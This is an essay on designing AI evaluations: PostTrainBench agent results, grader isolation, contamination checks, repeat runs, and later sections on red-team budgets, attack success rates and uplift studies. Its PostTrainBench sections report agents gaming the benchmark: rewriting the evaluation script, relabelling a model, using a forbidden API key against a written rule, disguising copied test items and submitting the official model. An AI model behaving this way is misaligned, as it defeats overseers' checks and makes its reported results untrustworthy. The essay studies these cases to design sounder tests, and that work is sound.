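scaled so that the weights add up to 1. In effect, each benchmark counts equally, and the score depends on how much of the gap between the base and official models the agent closed. Opus 4.6 closed 15.7 of 43.6 points, or 36% of the gap on average.

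That overstates what the training achieved, because a few examples in the prompt already bring the base models to 18.1%. The agent's five-point lead over that figure comes entirely from BFCL, and on the other six benchmarks taken together, its models did slightly worse than the base models with examples. Rank and colleagues expect that agents can get from 7.5% to around 30% fairly easily, mainly by teaching a model to follow instructions and format its answers.

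Agents beat the official models in three cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max got Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, against 67% for Google's version. An agent also got SmolLM3-3B to 91% on BFCL, against 84% for the official version. In the third case, an agent got Gemma to 33% on GPQA, against 31% for the official version, but this is weak evidence because, with 448 questions, each score has a margin of error of about four points. The BFCL leads are large enough to take seriously, but the agent only had to raise one score, while Google had to build a model that could do many things.

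### Isolating the machine

The tester first has to separate the system being tested from whatever will score it. Rank and colleagues told agents to work only in their own directory and not to change the evaluation script. But an instruction is not enough, because in an early version of the benchmark, with a simpler prompt, a Codex agent rewrote part of the evaluation software to inflate its score. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) describes later experiments of the same kind in which the agent cannot edit the scripts. Rogge (2026), in *Evaluating agents on the Hub*, notes that grading may need its own container (a closed-off software environment).

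Even when the script is locked, an agent can affect how it runs through the files it submits. Gemini 3 Pro trained a SmolLM3 model for one conversation format, then found that the script would use another. It couldn't change the script, so it relabelled its model as a Qwen model, which made the script choose a different format. The agent mentioned this in its final message. A scorer should check that a submitted model matches its label.

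Internet access is harder to deal with. A real engineer would have it, and an agent needs it to find data, but the test questions and the official models are online too. A tester can allow only approved sites or provide a stored copy of part of the web, but both make the test less realistic.

The worst gap was that agents had access to a key for OpenAI's paid service. The evaluation script needed the key because some of the benchmarks use an OpenAI model to grade answers, but agents could also use it to have a stronger model write their training data. Rank and colleagues added a warning against this to the script. About two and a half hours into one session, GPT-5.1 Codex Max's output mentioned the rule. Around hour seven, after several failed attempts at training, the agent used the key to generate data anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text available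 to the agent. The better solution is to keep the key out of the agent's reach, on a separate server that accepts a model's answers and returns only a grade.

### Metering each resource

PostTrainBench fixes the processor and the number of hours, but not the amount spent on the agent's own model. Rank and colleagues report this spending "per run", which apparently means a full pass of 28 sessions, since the single session described above cost less than $5.

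| Agent | Model charges | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max in Claude Code | About $910 | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | $600–750 | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | About $420 | 17.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in OpenCode | About $250 | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | About $85 | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.2 in Codex | Under $35 | 21.4% |

Qwen3 Max cost at least 26 times as much as GPT-5.2 and did no better than the unmodified base models. Many of its sessions ended early without producing a usable model. Higher spending therefore didn't guarantee a higher score across agents, though it could still matter for a given agent. GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 13.8% to 17.8% at a higher reasoning setting that used 2.8 times as many tokens, but GPT-5.1 Codex Max fell from 19.7% to 17.2% at a higher setting that used about twice as many.

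The organisers' ranking therefore limits processor time to ten hours but sets no limit on spending. The processor adds up to $30 a session, or $840 a pass, which brings the total to roughly $1,500 for Opus 4.6 and no more than $875 for GPT-5.2. The ratio between these totals is much smaller than the ratio between the model charges alone, but Opus 4.6 still costs a lot more for 1.8 extra points.

The meter should record how much a system uses as well as its limit. Agents could check a timer, but many stopped long before it ran out. GPT-5.3 Codex averaged 53 minutes at its medium setting and 99 minutes at its high setting. When Rank and colleagues varied the time limit, Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten hours. They also tried a 20-hour limit but abandoned it because agents often stopped before the tenth hour.

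Anyone repeating the test elsewhere needs the same processor, because a faster one can do more computation within the same time cap. As of June 2026, the instructions in aisa-group's *PostTrainBench* are for the team's own computing cluster, and support for rented hardware is planned.

### Keeping the test sealed

PostTrainBench has no strictly withheld test. Agents may run the evaluation script on the target benchmark as often as they like, and the organisers use the same benchmark for the final score. An agent that tries ten versions of its model and keeps the best-scoring one gains some points by luck. NIST avoided this in LoReHLT by encrypting the test material and withholding scores until the end, and Continual-ARC verifies its entries on private rules.

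Access to the test also lets an agent study it. Opus 4.6 looked up which BFCL questions its model had got wrong and wrote training examples aimed at those failures. Kimi K2.5 read the HealthBench files, worked out the themes and grading criteria, and produced data to match. Rank and colleagues count both as contamination, although their rules allow agents to look at the questions. Learning what a benchmark requires is hard to distinguish from copying it once the agent can read the questions.

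One remedy would be to let agents practise on half of the questions and score them on the other half. For GPQA, this would widen the margin of error on a score of 33% from about four points to six. It also wouldn't work with public benchmarks, because an agent with internet access can download the scoring half. The organisers would need unpublished questions.

Even careful agents can contaminate their data by accident. The public copy of BFCL has a portion labelled "train" that contains the test. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on it, including with three of the four base models in the ten-hour sessions. The same agent beat Google's model with a score of 89%. Flagged sessions receive the base model's score, so the 89% session presumably passed the check, but a tester relying on that result should first read the session's training data.

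### Logging the run

A tester can't check for such things without a record of what the agent did. The log should include every command, every file downloaded, the training data, the time and the charges, and it should be stored where the agent can't edit it. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* now requires a full log for every successful attempt, after the organisers found repeated cheating on their leaderboard.

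*Structured Recipe Optimization* adds a content digest of each data source, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file changes. Someone can use the digests months later to confirm that the archived data is the data the agent used.

Some violations in the PostTrainBench logs were easy to find because agents described what they were doing in code comments. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions as training data and wrote that it was repeating them "to overfit to GPQA". Other violations were less obvious. In one case, Opus 4.6 copied HumanEval problems and added "_custom" to the function names, but left the logic and tests unchanged. An exact-match search for the original names would have missed them.

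### Checking for violations

Rank and colleagues use another agent, GPT-5.1 Codex, as the judge. It reads the code from each session and gives separate verdicts on whether the agent trained on test data and whether it used a forbidden model. If the judge finds a violation, the session gets the base model's score.

The judge raised 23 flags across five of the agents in the later round of testing. Opus 4.6 had 12 in 84 sessions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. The judge also caught Kimi K2.5 submitting the ready-made official version of Qwen3-1.7B after repeatedly failing to train the model itself. The agent explained in its code that its own attempts had produced "garbage output".

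Opus 4.6 was both the best agent and the worst offender, which Rank and colleagues take as a sign that more capable agents find more ways to cheat. That may be true, but their results support it only weakly, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall without a single flag.

The check has gaps. The judge's instructions cover data and models but not unauthorised use of keys, so it could pass a session like the one in which GPT-5.1 Codex Max used OpenAI's service. The judge also comes from the same company as some of the agents it checks. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss violations or flag sessions that have none. A tester can estimate how often this happens by having people read a random sample of sessions, but the sample has to be fairly large. If they read 20 sessions that the judge had passed and found no violations, as many as 14% of all the sessions it passed could still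 contain violations.

The penalty is also mild. Suppose a base model scores 10%, honest training would raise that to 30%, and training on the test would raise it to 90%. If the judge catches cheating half the time and gives those runs the base model's score, cheating yields 50% on average, well above the honest score. Honest training yields a higher average score only if the judge catches more than three-quarters of cheating. And an agent whose honest attempts have all failed, like Kimi K2.5 in that session, would not lower its score by getting caught. Today's agents may not make this calculation, but a developer who used these scores to train an agent would be rewarding it for cheating. Terminal-Bench scores an attempt as zero if the agent exploits a loophole, and removes the whole submission for what it classes as cheating.

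The penalty also makes scores harder to interpret. Eight of the 12 flags for Opus 4.6 were on HumanEval, where it had only 12 sessions. If each flag was for a different session, eight of the 12 scores behind its 24.7% average there are base scores, so the average doesn't show how well the agent trains a model without cheating. It would help to publish a second average for the clean sessions alone. That average would also be biased, because agents may cheat mostly when honest work is going badly, but readers could compare the two.

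The written rules in PostTrainBench seem to have reduced cheating without eliminating it. In preliminary trials for *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents doing the same kind of task without the rules cheated in four out of five sessions. This is only a rough indication, because the trials had few sessions and used different models and time limits.

### Repeating the run

Two sessions with the same agent, model and benchmark can end very differently, since one bad decision in the third hour may waste the rest. Rank and colleagues ran the leading agents three times and most of the others once. Opus 4.6 averaged 23.2% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and GPT-5.2 averaged 21.4% with a deviation of 2.4. The standard error of the difference between them is

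$$\sqrt{\frac{1.8^2}{3} + \frac{2.4^2}{3}} \approx 1.7$$

The gap of 1.8 points is therefore about one standard error. If the two agents were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear more than a third of the time. A 95% interval for the true difference runs from about 3 points in favour of GPT-5.2 to about 7 in favour of Opus 4.6. The data are too noisy to show which agent is better, even though the table ranks Opus 4.6 first and GPT-5.2 third.

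The interval is this wide partly because three runs are too few to measure the spread well. If the measured standard deviation is 1.8, the true value could plausibly be between about 0.9 and 11.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ points at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of each agent, where σ is the standard deviation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found a typical deviation of 1.5 points when agents repeated a set of software tasks. By this formula, detecting a 2-point difference there takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a later study of coding agents, follows the same recommendations.

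PostTrainBench is noisier. Detecting a true difference of 1.8 points between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 would take about 22 full passes of each, at a total cost of up to about $52,000. That seems too much to pay to separate two agents so close together. Far fewer runs are enough to show the difference between Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, which scored 9.9%.

Scores on individual benchmarks vary much more between sessions than the average score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 30.8% on BFCL with a deviation of 50.8 points, probably because some sessions nearly solved the task while others failed or had their scores thrown out by the judge. A customer who can run an agent only once would care about that spread at least as much as the average.

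### Reporting the result

A report should let a reader check that each cap held and see how much of it the system used. For the clinic's software, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Records | 200 allowed, 200 used, none bought |
| Time | Two days allowed, 31 hours used |
| Money | $500 allowed, $412 used ($290 for processors, $122 for model charges) |
| Coder's help | Two hours allowed, 1 hour 40 minutes used |
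| Runs | Three, scoring 77%, 78% and 79% on the withheld records |
| Violations | None found in the logs; two people read all three |
| Conditions | Supplier's standard package, with its version number and the date of the prices |

A benchmark that stays open for months also needs a record of its changes. According to PostTrainBench's online changelog, the organisers reran some sessions of five agents in March 2026 because agents had edited the template that formats conversations. In April they added "reprompted" entries, in which a person tells the agent to continue each time it stops early.

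The conference version of *PostTrainBench*, from later in 2026, reports 27.9% for the best agent, up from 23.2%, while the official models stay at 51.1%. On the website, Claude Opus 4.7 moved into first place on April 24. GPT-5.5 was added five days later, and the changelog listed no new leader as of late May. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page takes its scores from the same leaderboard, so it isn't a second measurement. All of these agents are now several releases old.

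The ordinary entries are roughly comparable over time, because the base models, benchmarks, processor and ten-hour limit stayed the same. The 4.7-point rise in the best score is large compared with the usual spread between runs. The reprompted entries belong in a separate comparison, because they measure how well an agent does when someone makes it use its time, and the original rules prohibited human interaction.

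### When the organisers do the training

PostTrainBench's organisers run the agents, but the agents do the training and submit a finished model, so the judge has to work out afterwards where that model came from. An older series of contests avoided this problem by having the organisers train every entry from scratch.

In the MineRL competitions, first held in 2019, entrants submitted programs that had to learn to obtain a diamond in the video game Minecraft. A player has to gather materials and make a series of tools before mining one. Programs could learn from recordings of human players as well as from their own practice. According to the organisers' *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020), winners of earlier reinforcement learning contests had often relied on hand-written features and large amounts of computation. The organisers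 wanted methods that learned from little practice.

Teams therefore submitted a learning program instead of a trained player. *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (Guss, Codel and Hofmann, 2019) describes a design in which the organisers would train each program from scratch for four days on specified hardware, with data and a version of the game that the teams had not seen. *Guaranteeing Reproducibility in Deep Learning Competitions* (2020) describes the final round, in which the organisers changed the game's textures so that everything looked different. They also limited each program to 8 million samples of play.

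Because the organisers retrain each program on their own machines, they can apply the caps directly instead of relying on a judge to enforce them. They stop each program after four days of practice, and they never use the team's trained player, so a team can't gain by secretly training one for a year. Retraining also removes much of the benefit of reporting the best of several runs. If a team got one lucky result from 20 training runs at home, the organisers' run produces a new result.

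The organisers add that retraining stops teams from using their knowledge of Minecraft to write a player by hand. New textures defeat a program that recognises wood by its exact colours, but they don't change the order in which a player must make the tools. A team could still put that order into its learning program unless another rule forbade it. Retraining also doesn't limit how long a team spends designing the program.

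The main cost is computation. The 2019 contest drew more than 660 submissions, and four days of training for each would have taken over seven years on a single machine. According to the organisers' paper *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (2021), Microsoft Research and the *Artificial Intelligence Journal* sponsored the computation for retraining and evaluation in 2020.

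PostTrainBench could borrow part of this method without much extra computing time. The organisers could ask each agent for its final training program and a list of its data, then run the program themselves on a clean machine, starting from the base model. Opus 4.5's last attempt at HumanEval started with only 48 minutes left, so repeating it should take a small fraction of the original ten hours. A ready-made model like the one Kimi K2.5 submitted would fail immediately, since no training program would reproduce it from the base model. The rerun would miss copied test questions, because they would be in the data and would raise the score just as much the second time. To catch those, the organisers would also have to score the retrained model on a version of the test that the agent had never seen, as MineRL did with its textures.

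## How the skill and budget of red teams change the result

A red-team result depends on the testers as well as the system. Contest organisers can rerun a training program on a clean machine and expect roughly the same score, but they can't expect a red team to repeat its result, because people learn from the first round, get tired, and think of different things on different days.

Suppose the clinic's supplier adds an assistant that answers staff questions about patient records. The assistant must not reveal a patient's details to anyone not authorized to see them, and a red team tries to make it do so. If the team fails, the assistant may be secure, or the testers may not have known what to try. If a team of specialists succeeds, the clinic still doesn't know whether a nosy employee could do the same.

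### How the number of attempts drives the success rate

The number of attempts is the easiest part of a team's budget to reason about. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

$$P(k) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
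| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a tester who makes 100 attempts will succeed at least once about 63% of the time. The tester could truthfully report a success rate of 1%, 63% or nearly 100% for the same assistant, depending on how many attempts count as one attack. Unequal budgets can also reverse a comparison. An assistant that fails once in a thousand attempts is ten times as safe as one that fails once in a hundred, but it will look much worse if the team makes 1,000 attempts on it and only ten on the other.

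By the same arithmetic, if a team makes 100 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. At that rate, someone who tries ten times has about a one in four chance of succeeding at least once.

Users as a group also make far more attempts than any red team. Suppose a weakness shows up once in 50,000 attempts. A team that makes 1,000 attempts has a 2% chance of seeing it. If 10,000 users make ten attempts each, there is an 86% chance that at least one of them sees it.

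The formula can't reliably convert a published rate from one budget to another, because real attempts are rarely independent. Say a team tries 100 forbidden requests once each and one succeeds. If every request has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts at each would succeed on about 63 of them. But the team could get the same result if one request always works and the other 99 never do, and then more attempts would add nothing. People also learn from their failures, so a skilled tester's tenth attempt may be much better than the first.

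### When success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for meaningfully comparing attack success rates. The quantities behind the two rates must be comparable (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). They argue that red-team studies often compare rates whose underlying quantities aren't comparable. This is like calling a new drug better because its two-year survival rate is higher than the old drug's three-year rate.

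One paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an established one, on the same model. The new method generated 392 responses to each request, and a scoring program chose the most promising one for judging. The established method got only one response per request. Even if each response has only a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will succeed. The two rates therefore don't show which method is better, and a fairer test would have given the established method 392 responses as well.

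Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how well repetition alone works. They sent 160 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the model set to give varied answers, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In a published comparison of 17 specialised methods with about the same number of attempts, the best scored 88% on that model, and most of the others scored below 60%. The judges differed, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but anyone who proposes a new method should first show that it beats plain repetition.

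In the published comparison, a single attempt at each unaltered request succeeded 31% of the time on that model. If every request had a 31% chance, at least one of 50 attempts would have succeeded for practically all of them. The observed 83% suggests that some requests almost never succeed, so the independence formula would have overstated the result.

The second condition fails when the judge makes mistakes. If α is the true success rate, the rate that the tester should expect to observe is

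$$\mathrm{E}(\text{observed rate}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The observed rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. So it isn't enough to report a judge's overall accuracy, and they recommend reporting its errors separately for each system and each attack method.

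Repeated attempts make false alarms much more likely. If a judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless answer, a perfectly safe assistant has about a 63% chance of appearing to fail at least once in 100 attempts. Someone should read every apparently successful attack before the team reports it.

The requests that red teams use may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that an earlier study had used to test for forbidden political activity. They judged that complying with one would clearly break the provider's policy and that complying with two clearly would not. The other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such a list is therefore weak evidence about a system's safety.

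A red team that only wants to know whether a weakness exists needs one confirmed success, however many attempts it takes. The team's budget matters when someone uses the result to calculate a success rate, or treats a lack of successes as evidence of safety.

### What a hurried team misses

Outside evaluators often have little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators had about a week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that a team with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses. It can use existing tests and simple prompts, but it usually has no time to design new tests, build tools for the model or repeat failed runs.

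To see how much time could matter, suppose a team needs 20 working days on average to find a certain weakness, and has the same chance of finding it each day until it does. It will find the weakness 22% of the time if it has five days and 63% of the time if it has 20. The real relationship between time and results is unknown. Charnock and colleagues draw on published reports and expert discussions, and have no experiment comparing what the same team finds in one week and in four.

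Longer tests may delay a release and take up the time of the company's staff. The developers may also change the model during the test, so the evaluators end up testing a version nobody will use.

The kind of access evaluators get matters as well as the time they have. An evaluator who can only send requests and read answers may not be able to tell whether a model lacks a skill or has it but refuses the request. Charnock and colleagues propose letting evaluators switch off safety filters, read the model's reasoning or train it further, depending on the risk. Evaluators need time to use such access, so full access for only three days would be of little use.

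These limits generally make a system look safer than it is, but a hurried team can also make it look more dangerous than it is. Charnock and colleagues point out that extra time reduces false alarms, because evaluators can check whether a worrying result repeats before they report it.

### What a skilled team finds that users don't

A strong red team can make a system look worse than it is in ordinary use. Suppose the clinic's red team includes the engineer who wrote the assistant's filters. The engineer may get a patient's details in ten minutes, using a method that a receptionist would be unlikely to think of. The clinic should fix the weakness, but it shouldn't conclude that its staff will see leaked records every day.

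Testers have to watch ordinary users to learn what those users will experience. This is called field testing. NIST (2025) used both red teaming and field testing in a pilot of its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications gave information about television series without spoilers, planned meals around a user's diet, or planned trips.

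NIST told its red teamers to break each application's rules, for example by getting it to reveal how a series ends. It told its field testers to use the application to find out something they wanted to know, and to stop once they had. A third method, model testing, used a fixed list of prompts. NIST designed the field testing to measure how often, and for whom, an application does good or harm in regular use, which a red team's success rate can't measure.

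The pilot report gives example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. Scores in different rows are not comparable because the applications had different tasks.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: trips | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B: television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C: meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The television application did worse with ordinary users than with people trying to break it. Its field testers gave it the best possible score for not revealing spoilers but poor scores for being helpful, complete and satisfying, so it may have been too cautious. These questionnaire scores may come from very few people, since each is a value that a single person could have given.

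NIST's annotators rated the red-team conversations as slightly riskier for all three applications. The two methods evidently measure different things, and the clinic would want both. It would use red teaming to check whether someone can extract a patient's details, and field testing to check whether the assistant refuses many of the staff's legitimate questions. NIST published a planning manual for such evaluations in September 2026.

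### Teams with the same hours

A cap on hours doesn't make red teams equal. The best-known evidence comes from *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND that tested whether the language models of summer 2023 would help people plan a biological attack. Each of twelve three-person teams had seven weeks, and at most 80 hours per person, to write a plan for one of four scenarios. Four teams, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models.

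Four experts scored each plan's biological feasibility from 1 to 9, and four others scored its operational feasibility on the same scale. The final score was the geometric mean of the two, so a plan weak in either respect scored low. Teams with a model averaged 0.22 points less than teams without one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.64). The published scores imply a 95% interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

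Mouton and colleagues added three teams with unusual backgrounds to one of the scenarios. The table shows all six results for it.

| Team | Access | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed expertise | Internet only | 3.57 |
| Mixed expertise | Internet and model A | 2.37 |
| Mixed expertise | Internet and model B | 3.24 |
| Little knowledge of biology or language models | Internet and model A | 2.12 |
| Little knowledge of biology or language models | Internet and model B | 1.25 |
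| Very experienced with language models | Internet and model B | 5.24 |

Teams given the same scenario, model and cap on hours scored from 1.25 to 5.24. Mouton and colleagues conclude that who was on the team appeared to matter more than access to a model. This is probably right, but the evidence comes from only one or two teams of each kind.

The top score is also less impressive than it looks. Because that team started late, only four experts scored its plan instead of eight, and they did not hold the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The plan would have scored about 4.7 with the same reduction, below the 5.11 of the best ordinary team. Mouton and colleagues attribute the team's result mainly to diligent reading, and its members' experience with language models did not seem to explain it. A report that describes its testers only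 as "experts" may therefore leave out the skill that mattered.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions each (156 hours) to complete a series of practical tasks. All of them had the internet, and about half also had the leading models of mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

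With so few successes, the trial could not have detected even a fairly large effect. It would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that access to models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

On the one task with enough successes to check, previous experience with biology or language models made no measurable difference to how much the models helped. This doesn't contradict Mouton and colleagues, because most participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience, so the trial compared novices with slightly more experienced novices.

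The number of hours people worked affected one conclusion. On the task of growing cells, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. This is another reason to report the hours used as well as the cap.

The participants' skill with the models mattered too. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the trial's transcripts and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* For one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing the right materials on paper. They found that only 29 of them went on to use a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of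 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

They also found that the 2025 models gave much worse advice when the prompts were poor, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. A trial of novices with today's models might therefore find a larger benefit. The 2025 result is evidence about those models as used by those people, and it would be unwise to take it as reassurance about newer models.

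A tester can also measure how long a red team takes to succeed instead of whether it succeeds. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active work to speed up a program with the help of a randomly assigned model. Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The task was ordinary research rather than red teaming, but testers could compare red teams' hours to first success in the same way. This would show a difference between two systems even if every team eventually succeeded against both.

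### A realistic adversary or the worst case

When a company tests whether its model could help someone cause serious harm, it has to decide how strong the red team should be. One position is that the team should have about the same staff, money and time as a realistic adversary, so that the test reflects real conditions. The other is that the company should spend as much as it can to find the worst the model could do.

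A test can match an adversary's skill and budget and still be demanding. The policy institute IAPS (2024) recommended simulating adversaries who are well resourced, persistent and highly motivated. AISI lists modelling threat actors as one use of its experiments on elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model.

The best argument for matching a red team's skill and budget to those of real adversaries is that an unlimited test can't separate one system from another. If each attempt has any chance of success, every system will fail after enough attempts. A company that restricts a model because forty specialists broke it in a year may take a useful tool away from millions of people to stop an attack that no real adversary could carry out. A matched test estimates the risk the company has to decide about.

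The best argument on the other side is that nobody knows what resources the adversary has. A company has one red team, while the world contains many possible attackers, who can share what they learn and keep trying for years. Underestimating the danger is also much worse than overestimating it, because people may die, whereas an overestimate loses the company some business. And the company can't take back a model whose weights it has already published.

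*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) considers it extremely likely that current evaluations miss some threats or fail to draw out a model's full abilities. Evaluators have more reason to trust their results if they have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. That reason no longer holds if an attacker steals the model's weights, since the attacker can then gain the same advantages.

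The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) combines the two positions in its rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI). The European Commission calls it a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act, but companies that sign must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. These methods must also "at least" match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the scenario and the tools the model is likely to have when it is used. Matching a realistic adversary is therefore the minimum, and a company that has better methods must use them.

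Under the Code, evaluators also need relevant expertise, adequate computing power, engineering help and, where appropriate, access to the model version with the fewest safety measures. They must have enough time, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what suits most cases. Charnock and colleagues call the 20 days a requirement, which slightly overstates it. Companies must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find anyone qualified.

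None of this sets the number of attempts, so two companies could both follow the Code and publish success rates that can't be compared. In a comparison of eight AI companies, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) mentions results reported as "pass@5", which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would score 67% on that measure if the attempts were independent.

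### Several budgets and a safety margin

If a red team with an ordinary adversary's resources succeeds, the danger is clear, but if it fails, a stronger adversary might still succeed. Failure by a team with every advantage is good evidence of safety, though its success doesn't show who else could do the same. A sensible compromise is to test at several budgets and require a safety margin above a realistic adversary's budget. An example of a company safety framework in METR (2025) likewise calls for both state-of-the-art elicitation and appropriate safety margins.

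Suppose a company thinks a realistic attacker could spend $10,000, and won't release a model if attacks succeed more than 10% of the time.

| Red team's budget | Success rate |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0% |
| $10,000 | 4% |
| $100,000 | 35% |

The model passes at the realistic budget but fails at ten times that amount. If the company requires a tenfold margin, it has to improve the safeguards first. A reader who thinks the attacker has $100,000 can reach a different decision from the same table, which wouldn't be possible if the company had published only the 4% figure.

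How large the margin should be depends on how long the model will stay in use and how fast attacks get cheaper. If the cost of an attack halves every year, a tenfold margin lasts a little over three years, but if it halves every three months, the margin lasts only ten months. AISI found that newer models make better use of large token budgets, which is a reason to avoid a small margin. A company can make the margin last longer by retesting, but only if it can still change or withdraw the model.

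Red-team tests need a margin for skill and access as well as money. An inexperienced team given another $100,000 worth of hours may find less than the right person would in one week. At least one of the budget levels should therefore add skill or access instead of hours.

### What a red-team report should state

Readers can't judge a success rate without knowing who produced it and how. NIST's questionnaire for the ARIA red teamers is a useful start. It covers how many attacks they tried, how many succeeded, how much effort was needed on a scale of 1 to 5, whether they had a strategy in advance, and whether it was obvious when an attack had worked. Success is often hard to determine. NIST's annotators recorded 741 uncalibrated verdicts on whether an application had broken its rules, and 111 of them (15%) were "unable to determine".

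Reports often leave out what the testers already knew. A team that attacked last year's version knows where to look for weaknesses, while a team that has never used a language model may spend its first day learning to use one. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) handles this well by disclosing that some of its participants, though novices in biology, had experience in evaluating models and writing prompts. Those participants may have got more out of a model than ordinary novices would.

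For the clinic's assistant, the report could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| People | Two security testers with five years' experience and two receptionists |
| Hours | 40 allowed per person over two weeks; 33 to 40 used |
| Access | The same chat window as staff, plus a written description of the filters |
| Attempts | 12 forbidden requests, each tried until it succeeded or reached 100 attempts; 997 attempts in total |
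| Successes | Three requests, after 4, 22 and 71 attempts; the security testers made all three |
| Judging | Two people read every apparent success; no unclear cases |
| Prior exposure | One security tester had attacked the previous version |

The overall success rate is 25%, or three of 12 requests. But if a clinic locks an account after ten suspicious requests, only one of the 12 would have succeeded before the lockout. The receptionists, who are more like the clinic's own staff, never succeeded, though this is weak evidence because there were only two of them.
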